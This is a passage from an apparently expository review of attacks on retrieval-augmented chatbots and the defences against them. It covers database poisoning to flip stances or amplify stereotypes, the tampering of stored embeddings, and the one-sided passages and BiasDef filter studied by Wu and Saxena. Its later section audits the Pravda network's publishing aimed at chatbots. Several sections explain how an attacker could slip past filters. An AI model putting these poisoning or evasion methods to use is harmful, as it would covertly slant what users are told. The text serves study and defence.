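*Random masking* is a defence against text that depends on a few exact tokens. The system makes three copies of each document, hides different tokens in each and averages their embeddings. With less than 30% of the tokens hidden, the attack still increased its share of the top-three places by more than 20 percentage points. Hiding more tokens weakened the attack but also made ordinary retrieval worse. The attack probably withstands masking largely because the rewriting spreads relevant phrases through the document.

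In *re-ranking*, a second retrieval model reorders the results of the first. When DPR reordered Contriever's results, the attack became somewhat weaker, presumably because the ten tokens suited one model better than the other, but it still worked fairly often. Any competent ranking model should score a document that covers a topic thoroughly as relevant.

Gong and colleagues did not test paraphrasing. Rewording every document before storing it would probably break up the ten-token string, but a faithful paraphrase would keep the added points and the stance. Rewording the user's question is less promising, because the attack already targets dozens of differently worded questions. The system in their tests also rewrote questions to fit the conversation, and the attack still worked.

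The results for masking and re-ranking concern only rankings, so it is unclear how much either would change the answers. Neither method checks whether the three selected documents all take the same side, though a system that selects for diversity might do so indirectly. An operator who keeps old versions of documents could also ask the same set of questions before and after each edit and look for documents that rise in the rankings for many of them. An honest edit that broadens a document could also raise its rankings in this way, so a person would still have to read the changes.

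### Amplifying stereotypes

Wang and colleagues tried to increase stereotyped answers about women, disabled people, older people and Asian people. Their Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack writes new documents and improves them over several rounds, using a score for each document *d*:

$$\text{Reward}(d) = \alpha_1 R_{\text{cred}}(d) + \alpha_2 R_{\text{auth}}(d) + \alpha_3 R_{\text{bias}}(d)$$

The first term rewards documents that have a factual basis and resemble genuine ones. The second rewards documents that sound authoritative because they cite institutions and invented studies. The third is the probability that a model gives the stereotyped answer after receiving the document. The α values set the weight of each term. The invented studies make this attack easier to expose than *Topic-FlipRAG*, because a reviewer who looks for one of them won't find it.

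The attack also moves the poisoned documents' stored embeddings towards the expected questions, puts these documents first in the index, and alters the prompt that presents them to the model. When an answer comes out biased, the attack makes another document from it and adds the document to the database.

For example, if a question's embedding is (1, 0) and a document's is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.6. Changing the document's stored embedding to (1.2, 0.8) raises the similarity to 0.83 and leaves the document's text the same. Somebody who audited only the text would miss the change, but an operator could find it by recalculating the embeddings from the documents and comparing them with the stored ones. The attack also requires extensive access, and someone who can alter the system's prompt may not need poisoned documents at all.

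Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, BBQ and StereoSet, and counted how often they chose the stereotyped option. On questions about age, the rate rose from 20% to 70% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20% to 90% for Llama. On questions about race, it rose by between 15 and 25 percentage points for the four models.

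The largest increase the paper reports is tenfold, from 5% to 50%, for Qwen on age. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/20 or 1/15, which suggests that each test had only about 20 or 15 questions. If so, the tenfold increase was from one stereotyped answer to ten. Every model became more biased in every test, so the effect is probably real, but the exact figures and the comparisons between models are unreliable.

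It is also unclear which part of the attack made it succeed. The poisoned documents reached the top results in every test, even with BM25, an older search method that matches words and doesn't use embeddings. The altered embeddings can't explain the BM25 result, so the documents' wording or their place in the index must have been enough.

The researchers' own defence adds random noise to the question's embedding, combines the results of several searches and gives the model instructions about fairness. With this defence, the share of stereotyped answers to gender questions ranged from 0 to 67%. The 67%, for Qwen on negatively worded questions, is higher than the 60% the paper reports elsewhere for the attack without a defence. The method also needs a list of groups and the stereotypes about them, which is unlikely to exist for a dam or a charity.

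### Who could make these changes

Zou and colleagues name three kinds of people who could poison a retrieval database: Wikipedia editors, company insiders, and people who publish web pages that are collected into the database. Web publishers don't need write access to the database. Wikipedia editors and insiders edit a source directly, and their edits face very different levels of review.

Wikipedia volunteers would probably remove a copied question or a string of odd tokens quickly. The rewriting in *Topic-FlipRAG* could last much longer, but it had the weaker effect when used alone. Wikipedia articles are also supposed to be balanced, so the attacker would have few one-sided pages to promote.

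A company database may be an easier target. An employee or contractor allowed to edit documents might face no routine review, and the database may already contain sales material or policy papers that argue for one side.

The size of the database matters too. *PoisonedRAG* worked among millions of passages, but the opinion tests in *Topic-FlipRAG* used material from a single debate website, where the edited documents probably had few rivals on each topic. Gong and colleagues also tested rankings on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, by editing the worst-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 29 topics. The attack raised the passage's rank 99% of the time, by 521 places on average, but it reached the top 50 only 18% of the time, even though the researchers tested it on the same ranking model they had used to design it. A real attacker could expect better results, because the questions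 were unusually varied and the starting positions unusually bad, but the debate-website results may still overstate what the attack would do in a large database.

None of these opinion or stereotype tests attacked a database that the public was using. Gong and colleagues ran their own system with LangChain, a common toolkit for building such systems, and Wang and colleagues used commercial models only inside a test set-up. Zou and colleagues also tried *PoisonedRAG* on a Wikipedia-based chatbot and an AI agent, apparently with databases they controlled. The three retrieval models in *Topic-FlipRAG* date from 2020 and 2021, and newer ones may rank the edited documents differently. Yang and colleagues found that much newer language models follow one-sided documents once they receive them, so the evidence about current models is better on this point.

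In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues say that attacks on a single question or narrow topic are limited in reach and poorly camouflaged. They propose a coordinated attack across a wider range of linked questions. This would make each document's contribution harder to notice, but the attacker would probably have to edit more documents, leaving more changes for an auditor to compare.

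## True but one-sided passages in a retrieval database

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses* (later renamed *Epistemic Bias Injection*), study an attacker who adds passages that may all be true but all favour one side. This attacker needs neither the string of odd tokens that *Topic-FlipRAG* partly depended on nor the citations to nonexistent studies in Wang and colleagues' documents.

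In one of their examples, a user asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. In the planted passage, several parents report persistent fatigue in their children after the injection. These reports may well be true, but they don't show that the vaccine caused the fatigue. The slanted answer calls the vaccine generally safe but mentions concerns among "some experts" about long-term side effects. The planted passage mentions only parents, so the answer it helped to produce goes beyond what the passage says.

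### Turning stance into a number

To measure slant, Wu and Saxena start with the embeddings *E*(*d*) of several passages that take different sides on one question. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the direction in which these embeddings are most spread out. A list of numbers *u*, with a length of 1, represents this direction. The *polarization score* of any passage is its position along it:

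$$\text{PS}(d) = u \cdot E(d)$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Two passages in favour of the Halvery Dam lie at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.3), and two against it lie at (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3). The passages differ only in the first number, so *u* is (1, 0), and the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.1. The analysis could equally have given (−1, 0), which would reverse every sign, so "positive" and "negative" only label the two ends. A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral, because the midpoint between the two sides here is 0.4.

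Only the shift between the clean and the poisoned database therefore counts as bias. For a set of retrieved passages, Wu and Saxena compare the average scores. If five passages score −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.02. If planted passages scoring 0.4 replace three of them, leaving one at 0 and one at 0.1, the average rises to 0.26, a shift of 0.24. The same formula can score an answer, since an answer is also a text.

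The score measures stance only if the passages differ more in stance than in anything else. If half of the dam passages were about fish and half were about electricity, *u* might mainly separate those two subjects. Opponents of the dam probably write more about fish, so the score would still partly follow stance, but it would also rise when an answer contained more about electricity.

### The test

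The attacker can add passages to the database but doesn't know its encoder, its existing contents, or the model that writes the answers. The attacker has a language model write eight passages with different views on a question, chooses one from either end of the range, and has the model write more passages with that view.

The main database, WIKI-BALANCE, has 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, or about ten pages per question. For each question, Wu and Saxena added one, five or ten passages that all favored the same side, and later repeated the test with passages favoring the opposite side. The system gave the model five passages and an instruction to think critically about them. The three models were Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question three times to reduce the effect of chance variation in its wording.

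These are the results for the DeepSeek model without any defence. The shifts are converted from the percentages in the paper.

| Passages added | Planted passages among the five | Relevant genuine pages among the five | Shift in answers, negative side | Shift in answers, positive side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

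A single planted passage almost always reached the model. When five were planted, the model received hardly any relevant genuine pages. The planted passages were written to answer the question, whereas the genuine ones were whole encyclopedia pages, many over 10,000 tokens long. Wu and Saxena also cite research suggesting that retrieval software favours machine-written text. In the larger database that Yang and colleagues used, seven planted documents per topic filled an average of only 1.4 to 1.7 of the five retrieval places. The attack's wording is subtle, but anyone who opened the five sources behind an answer might notice that they all made much the same case.

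It's hard to tell how much a shift of 0.12 matters. Wu and Saxena describe it as 203% of the average distance from zero before the attack, but zero has no fixed meaning, so the percentage doesn't either. They acknowledge that they don't know how large a shift would change how a reader interprets an answer.

They conclude that larger models are no more robust. Their figures support this when most of the retrieved passages are planted, but a single planted passage affected GPT-4.1 less than the DeepSeek model or Llama. GPT-4.1's answers shifted by 36 to 40% of their average distance from zero, compared with 67 to 92% for the DeepSeek model and 79 to 100% for Llama.

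Attackers seem to have less influence on topics with a more settled answer. Wu and Saxena also tested HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, some of which ChatGPT had extended into open-ended ones, such as how two film directors' national backgrounds shaped their work. The largest shift there was about 0.06, half the largest shift on WIKI-BALANCE. As a percentage it is large (454%) only because the starting scores were so close to zero. The comparison is rough, since every question has its own direction *u*, but the result is plausible because fewer true statements favour the weaker side of a settled question, and the model may already have learned the answer.

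On Reddit-Dialogues, a set of online conversations, the largest shift was only about 0.01. The planted passages had far more competition in this dataset, where even ten of them equaled only a fifth of the average number of genuine passages per question.

### Why fact-checking doesn't help

Wu and Saxena ran the passages through WikiCheck, a program that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It labeled 71% of the sentences in genuine passages as lacking enough information, and 68 to 69% of those in planted passages. Among the rest, the average share labeled as supported was 0.63 for genuine passages, 0.73 for planted passages on one side and 0.79 for planted passages on the other.

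A filter that removed the passages with the least support would therefore tend to remove genuine ones first. It would also have little evidence to work with, because only about six sentences in a 20-sentence passage would get a verdict.

These figures are much weaker evidence that the planted passages are true. WikiCheck refuted more than a third of the checkable sentences in the genuine passages, even though those passages apparently came from Wikipedia, the source it consults. Wu and Saxena suggest that some sentences are true only in the context of the whole passage, and that WikiCheck makes mistakes. They had instructed the model that wrote the planted passages to keep to the facts, but models don't always follow such instructions. Yang and colleagues had people check a large sample of their planted documents, so their experiment is better evidence that true statements alone can shift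 an answer.

Even a perfect fact-checker would pass the sentence about the HPV vaccine if the parents really had reported fatigue. But a reader can't judge those reports without knowing how often unvaccinated children are tired.

### Retrieving a more varied set

If the planted passages all make the same case, a system could refuse to retrieve five versions of it. *Maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), a method from the 1990s, chooses passages one at a time. Each time, it takes the passage *d* with the highest value of

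$$\lambda\, \text{sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda) \max_{d_j \in S} \text{sim}(d,d_j)$$

Here *q* is the question, *S* is the set of passages already chosen, and λ is usually 0.5. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises similarity to the closest passage in *S*.

Suppose the first passage chosen is a planted one. A second planted passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.95 to the first passage, so its value is 0.45 − 0.475, or −0.025. A genuine page with a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.5 to the first passage has a value of 0.35 − 0.25, or 0.10, so it is chosen second.

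With ten planted passages per question, MMR reduced the average number among the five retrieved from 4.9 to about 1.4. SMART, a related method that also checks for contradictions between passages, reduced it to about 1.2. But both methods avoid repetition whether or not there is an attack, and in a clean database they cut the number of relevant pages retrieved from 3.2 to about 1.7. They also gave no protection against a single planted passage, which repeats nothing, and the DeepSeek model's answers then shifted slightly more with MMR than with no defence.

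Wu and Saxena also tested Wang and colleagues' random-noise defence. It shouldn't help much, because noise hardly changes which passages lie closest to the question in an embedding with hundreds of numbers. The reported figures conflict. In one table, planted passages made up only about a fifth of those retrieved, but in others almost no relevant pages remained and the retrieved passages were as slanted as with no defence.

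Varied content also doesn't guarantee balanced opinions. Five documents could praise the Halvery Dam for its electricity, irrigation, flood control, jobs and engineering without repeating one another. Yang and colleagues compared MMR with a fixed quota of two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. A small classifier trained on other topics labels the 20 best matches by stance, and the system picks the most relevant documents of each kind. If there are too few of one kind, it searches down to the 50th match, then fills any remaining places by relevance alone.

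When the planted documents opposed the proposition, MMR let through slightly fewer of them than the quota did (0.90 per question against 0.99). Yet the average stance of the answers was −0.148 with MMR and +0.038 with the quota, on a scale from −1 to +1. The number of planted documents alone can't explain this difference, so the other documents must matter too. When the planted documents supported the proposition, the two methods did not differ clearly.

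At the two highest doses, the quota alone moved the average 0.19 to 0.29 closer to zero. A prompt instruction to weigh both sides, with the documents unchanged, moved it only 0.02 to 0.13. With the quota and the instruction together, no clear lean remained in the main tests. In a clean database, a model rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for covering the arguments, up from 4.0, and found hardly any change in accuracy.

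The quota depends on correct labels. The program classified 90.5% of the planted documents correctly, but most of its mistakes overall confused support with opposition. An attacker might also fill the opposing places with weak arguments, an attack that Yang and colleagues did not test. On a settled question, giving both sides equal places would itself be misleading. For example, a system that applied the quota to the HPV vaccine would look for two documents against it.

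### How BiasDef works

Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, looks for highly relevant passages whose stance differs from that of the rest:

1. The system retrieves more candidates than it needs, such as 20 for the five places.
2. The filter finds the direction in which the candidates' embeddings are most spread out and gives each candidate a polarization score.
3. It ranks the candidates by similarity to the question and tries a cut at each point in the ranking. Each time, it compares the scores above the cut with the scores below.
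4. It chooses a cut where the two groups differ most and drops everything above it.
5. The five best-ranked passages that remain go to the model.

To compare the groups, the filter divides the scores into ranges and calculates the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here *P* is the share of passages above the cut whose scores fall in range *i*, and *Q* is the share of passages below the cut whose scores do. The divergence is zero when the two groups have the same mix of scores.

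Suppose that three planted passages head a list of 20 and all strongly favour the dam. Among the 17 genuine passages, only one does, and it is near the bottom. With just two ranges, "strongly favourable" and "everything else", the divergence peaks after the third passage:

| Place of the cut | Strongly favourable above | Strongly favourable below | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 1st passage | 1 of 1 | 3 of 19 | 1.85 |
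| After the 2nd | 2 of 2 | 2 of 18 | 2.20 |
| After the 3rd | 3 of 3 | 1 of 17 | 2.83 |
| After the 4th | 3 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 1.53 |

The filter uses stance to choose a cutoff in the relevance ranking, then drops every passage above it. It would therefore also drop a balanced genuine page that ranked second, between the planted passages. One version of the paper adds two corrections. The filter first restores dropped passages whose scores resemble those below the cutoff. It then removes any passage whose embedding is close to the remaining suspect group, using the same kind of distance as Xian and colleagues' detector for medical databases.

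### What the filter gains and costs

With five or ten planted passages per question, BiasDef left an average of about one among the five passages that reached the model. Wu and Saxena report that it removed all the planted passages for more than 70% of the questions. If that was also true at these higher doses, planted passages must still have filled more than three of the five places, on average, for the remaining questions, so the attack still largely worked on a minority of questions.

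The filter made the shift in answers roughly 2.5 to 9 times smaller, depending on the model and the database. The higher figures slightly overstate the improvement. For the DeepSeek model on WIKI-BALANCE, the reported factor of 8.8 is close to the average of six ratios, one for each dose and side. One of these ratios is about 20, because hardly any shift remained in that case. The average shift fell from about 0.082 to 0.013, a factor of about six, which is still a large improvement.

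The filter also loses some relevant pages when nobody has attacked the database. The paper's recall measure, the share of the five places that went to relevant genuine pages, fell from 0.64 to 0.56, or from 3.2 pages to 2.8. This happens because the filter looks for the best cut in every list of candidates and never tests for an attack. In a clean database, the pages above that cut are the ones closest to the question. BiasDef still loses far fewer relevant pages than MMR or SMART, and it adds less than half a second to each answer.

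The filter could itself slant an answer by dropping genuine pages. Wu and Saxena apparently measure each shift from the answers the same method gives with a clean database, so this slant would not count as bias. Without an attack, the answers' average distance from zero was 0.069 with the filter and 0.060 without it. Wu and Saxena take this as a sign that the filter doesn't wrongly discard more pages with strong views. It could also mean that the filter sometimes removes one side of a genuine dispute.

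### What the theorems assume

Three theorems support the basic filter. The first covers an ideal case in which every planted passage is closer to the question than every genuine one and scores further in the attacker's direction. The divergence then has a local peak at the cut that exactly separates the two groups, though it may be higher at another cut. Even in Wu and Saxena's own attack, the ideal case held only approximately, with more than 74% of the planted passages meeting both conditions.

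The second theorem allows for overlap and limits how far the chosen cut can be from the ideal one. With probability 1 − δ,

$$\lvert \hat{t} - t^* \rvert \le \frac{C\, n^{-2/5} \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}}{f(t^*)\, \chi^2}$$

Here *t̂* is the chosen cut, *t\** is the ideal one, *n* is the number of candidates, and *f* measures how densely the candidates lie around the ideal cut. The term χ² is large when planted and genuine passages differ sharply in stance. *C* is an unspecified constant, so the formula shows how the limit changes but doesn't give its size. For 20 candidates, *n*<sup>−2/5</sup> is 0.30, and shrinking it tenfold would take more than 6,000 candidates. The filter cuts between similarities that range only from 0 to 1, so the theorem may not guarantee anything useful for a list of 20.

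The third theorem limits the share of planted passages among those that the filter keeps:

$$\text{planted share} \le \frac{w_2\, \rho}{w_1\, \alpha + w_2\, \rho}$$

*w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of genuine and planted passages among the candidates, α is the share of genuine passages that the filter keeps, and ρ measures how much the two groups overlap in similarity to the question. If five of the 20 candidates are planted, ρ is 0.2, and the filter keeps 90% of the genuine passages, then planted passages make up at most 0.05 / (0.675 + 0.05), or about 7%, of the passages left after filtering.

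This limit applies to all the passages the filter keeps, but the model receives only the top five. In the example, the filter keeps about 13.5 genuine passages on average and at most one planted one. A planted passage that remains will usually rank near the top because the attacker wrote it to match the question, so it could take one of the five places, or 20% of what the model receives. The limit is also reliable only if the filter puts the cut near the point where the two groups' similarities cross over, and that point is difficult to find.

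### One kind of score in three roles

The attacker uses a polarization score to choose passages, Wu and Saxena use one to measure the damage, and the filter uses one to place the cut. The directions *u* are not identical, because the attacker uses a different encoder and the filter finds its direction from the retrieved candidates. But all three scores depend on the assumption that the widest spread among the embeddings reflects stance.

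Suppose the measure of bias mainly reflected style, with policy reports at one end and encyclopedia prose at the other. The attacker would choose the passage most like a policy report, and the model would pick up some of its style. The filter would remove the planted passages, and the answers would sound like an encyclopedia again. The tables would show a successful attack and a successful defence, even if the opinions in the answers had never changed.

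There is some evidence against this. A language model acting as a judge found that passages with very different scores tended to express different views, and Wu and Saxena found the same when they read passages themselves. They did not test the score on outside readers, and they leave open how well it matches human judgement.

Results from independent measures are more convincing. Yang and colleagues found shifts in the attacker's direction without using a polarization score, and they used human-reviewed labels to check the model that scored their answers. *Confundo* (2026) tunes its planted texts against one sentiment-scoring program and measures the answers with another, though a negative tone is not quite the same as opposition. It is therefore fairly well established that one-sided documents can change the stance of an answer. The size of Wu and Saxena's shifts and the gains from their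 filter depend much more on the polarization score.

The filter may also be detecting near-copies rather than slant. All the planted passages for a question come from one parent text, so their embeddings probably lie close together. When ten of them are among 20 candidates, the direction of widest spread may separate these near-copies from everything else. A lone planted passage has no copies, and BiasDef still kept most of those from the model. But a lone planted passage probably ranks first in many cases, so a filter that always dropped the top passage would catch many of them without measuring stance. The comparison didn't include that rule, so it's unclear how much the stance score contributes.

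### Can a moderate attacker stay hidden?

Wu and Saxena argue from their results that neither the attacker nor the defender has a lopsided advantage. Extreme planted passages stand apart from the genuine ones, so the filter can find them. The attacker can make them more moderate so that they blend in, but then they should have less effect on the answers.

This is partly right. In the earlier example, three passages at 0.4 shifted the average score of the five retrieved passages by 0.24. Three passages at 0.2 would shift it by only 0.12. But the attacker could make up for much of the loss by adding more passages. Five at 0.2 would fill all five places and shift the average by 0.18. The test on WIKI-BALANCE suggests that filling nearly all the places isn't hard.

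On a bitterly disputed topic, many genuine passages may already be extreme, so a planted passage can be extreme without standing out. Suppose the five retrieved passages score 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, an average of zero. If planted passages at 0.4 replace the one at 0 and one of those at −0.4, the average rises to 0.24. The effect is as large as before, but the planted passages score no higher than the two genuine ones at 0.4. In the 20-passage example, if eight of the 17 genuine passages, rather than one, strongly favoured the dam, the divergence at the correct cut would fall from 2.83 to 0.75, a difference small enough that it could easily arise by chance.

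An attacker could also make passages slightly less relevant instead of less slanted. The filter relies on planted passages being the closest matches, but they only need to be among the top five to reach the model. In Wu and Saxena's test with one planted passage per question, the filter missed 26 to 29% of the passages that were both extreme and unusually relevant, and 86 to 93% of those that lacked one or both qualities. The figures don't separate less relevant passages from less extreme ones, and some of the passages the filter missed may have ranked too low to reach the model.

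Only the second theorem includes a measure of the difference in stance, and it sets an upper limit on the filter's error. When the two groups have similar stances, the limit is loose, so large errors are possible but not proven. None of the theorems covers the effect on answers, so they can't show how much influence an attacker loses by being moderate.

To test this directly, researchers could write passages at several levels of slant, from barely noticeable to extreme, and vary how many they add and how relevant they are. For each combination, they would record how many passages the filter misses and how far the answers' stance shifts, as judged by people or an independent program. Detecting the smallest shifts would take many questions. If the claim is right, no combination should both get past the filter and shift the answers much.

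Wu and Saxena tested BiasDef only against passages written without regard to the filter, and a limited search of later papers found no test against an attacker who knows how it works and writes passages to get around it. *DiscourseFlip*, by Gong and colleagues, surveys defences that reword the question, filter out unnatural text or have the model answer from each document separately, but none that filter by stance. Yang and colleagues' quota hasn't been tested against an adaptive attacker either. Such an attacker could prepare without access to the system by using a public encoder to calculate polarization scores for a set of similar passages, then adjusting a text before publishing it.

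## Web pages published for chatbots to find

Wu and Saxena's attacker could add passages directly to a database, but on the open web anyone can publish a page that a chatbot may retrieve. Political and commercial campaigns already publish material that seems intended for chatbots. Researchers have found plenty of it but have had much more trouble showing that it changes chatbots' answers.

### A network of copied news

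*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, describes 193 connected websites that spread pro-Russian content. Researchers now usually call these sites the Pravda network, though the network has no connection with the Russian newspaper *Pravda*.

The oldest sites date from 2013 and carry mostly harmless local news about places in Russia and Ukraine. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In June 2023 they launched five more for readers in Western countries, including France, Germany and the United States.

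None of the sites produced original content. Software copied text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated it where necessary. The translations could be clumsy, and one French article turned the surname of Catherine Colonna, a former foreign minister, into "The Column".

The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, or roughly 1,700 a day. Each site averaged about 31,000 visits in November 2023. If the sites were still publishing at the same rate, they received about three visits for each new article. The French site did not appear among the first search results for broad terms such as "France Ukraine", but it could rank at the top for narrow queries about current events.

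### Who the pages are for

The claim that the network targets AI systems comes mainly from the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation. In February 2025 it introduced the term *LLM grooming* for publishing false stories in bulk to influence language models. Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers cautiously to a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. The project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* gives the reasoning, describing the sites as so hard for people to use that automated collection seemed to be their main purpose.

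The network's output makes this plausible. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. But the same facts fit other explanations. The operators were running news portals nearly a decade before ChatGPT existed, and pages made to attract search engines would look much the same. About 40 of the sites were in Russian and used the names of Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so their intended readers may well have been people living there. A contractor trying to impress a funder with large numbers would also have little reason to care whether anyone read the articles.

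The evidence of intent is more direct for other operations. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia, reference sites for AI developers to collect, and an operation in Germany with more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. This account is second-hand, and the plans don't show that the operation worked.

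Other governments apparently have similar ambitions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. None had a named author. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian described the aim as priming chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The reports were closer to subtle bias than the Pravda network's copied news, because the site presented them as original research.

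### One third or one twentieth

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a test the following month in which only 5% of answers supported such claims. They also criticise NewsGuard's methods in their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. The Decoder describes the design of NewsGuard's audit.

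| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories from the network | 13: five based on NewsGuard's, three on widely debunked claims and five on details found only in pro-Kremlin sources |
| Repetition | Not clear from the criticism | Four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, for 416 answers |
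| What counted | Repeating a false claim, including some cases where the chatbot flagged it as disinformation, according to the critics | Confirming a false claim, with a separate count of links to the network |
| Result | 33% repeated false claims | 5% confirmed false claims and 8% linked to the network |

The scoring may explain much of the gap. If a chatbot describes a false story but warns that it is disinformation, counting the answer as a repetition makes the chatbot look much worse than it is. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring rules. Outsiders therefore can't rescore NewsGuard's answers to find out how much each difference matters.

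The lower figure also has limits. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. This made the answers easy to score, but people who ask for a news summary or help with an essay might get different results. The sample is also effectively smaller than 416, because the answers came from 52 combinations of question and chatbot, each repeated eight times. For three of the questions, Copilot linked to the network all eight times.

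Nearly every question in both audits asked about a claim already known to be false, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users encounter the network's claims. In a small follow-up test, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no links to the network. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and pointed to fact-checkers. The writer calls the test anecdotal.

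The chatbots in the Alyukov study also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, but never linked to the network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to it, and those 28 made up more than a quarter of Copilot's answers. Across all the chatbots, only four answers used a link to the network to support a false claim.

The source of most of the false answers is therefore unclear. Gemini may have guessed, relied on other websites or learned the claims in training, and counting links can't distinguish these possibilities. The study is useful evidence about what chatbots retrieve from the web, but it does little to rule out influence through training data.

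The other 30 answers that linked to the network did not confirm the false claims, but only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Nine associated the claim with disinformation outlets or campaigns, ten called it unverified, and ten described "conflicting reports". Describing "conflicting reports" is closer to subtle bias than repeating the claim outright, because it can make an invented story sound like one side of a real disagreement.

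### Questions that few people have written about

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots use the network's pages mainly when asked about a *data void*, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. If somebody asks whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, a chatbot can retrieve only a few of the thousands of relevant news reports and fact-checks. A question about 13 particular laboratories in Armenia has far fewer good matches, so a copied propaganda article may be among the closest.

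The results fit this explanation. None of the 96 answers to the three broad questions linked to the network, while 34 of the 320 answers to the ten narrower questions did. But three questions are a small sample of well-covered topics, and half the narrower questions produced no links either. The researchers also based some narrower questions on stories they had found only in pro-Kremlin sources, which made a match more likely.

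A data void doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. The researchers argue that operators trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure topics instead of copying everything. But a publisher that copies everything will fill many gaps without looking for them. An invented event also starts in a data void, because nobody else has reason to write about it until a fact-checker notices the story. Lawfare argues that propagandists can exploit a void by repeating the same terms across many fringe sites until AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts the targeting of data voids as part of "LLM grooming".

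A shortage of good sources may explain when the network's pages reach a chatbot, but not why the operators publish them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines add warnings to queries with few reliable results and work with news organisations to fill the gaps. That could help with lasting topics, such as the Armenian laboratories, but journalists can't write in advance about every story somebody might invent. Search engines could block the network's known addresses much faster, though the text would still be available from the sources the network copied.

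### Audits in 2026

The largest recent audit found very few links to the Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

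The share of answers citing hostile-state sources did not rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election supports this, since 20.9% of the Russian-language answers in that case also cited hostile-state sources.

Their results also complicate the data-void explanation, because these citations appeared most often on well-documented topics. The finding is only weak evidence about the Pravda network itself, which supplied few of the citations. It may also depend on language, since a topic can have plenty of good coverage in Latvian while state media supply much of the coverage in Russian.

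The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. An accurate answer can still reflect a state outlet's choice of which facts to mention. The audit counted citations and didn't measure stance, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Journalists and campaigners have reported similar problems with openly Russian outlets. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from EU-sanctioned state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported such citations in July. A legal ban on an outlet evidently doesn't keep its articles out of chatbots' search results.

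Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* describes an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR into the Pravda network's German site. The site had published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, an average of over 700 a day, but its output had fallen to about 100 a day in June 2026. NDR's journalist concluded that the articles were meant mainly for chatbots. In NDR's test, chatbots named the network as a source for only two of 30 queries.

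Some people reach the network through chatbots. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports web-traffic data for late 2025 in which Claude supplied almost a tenth of the referrals to News Pravda. The site has so few readers that this could still be a small number of people.

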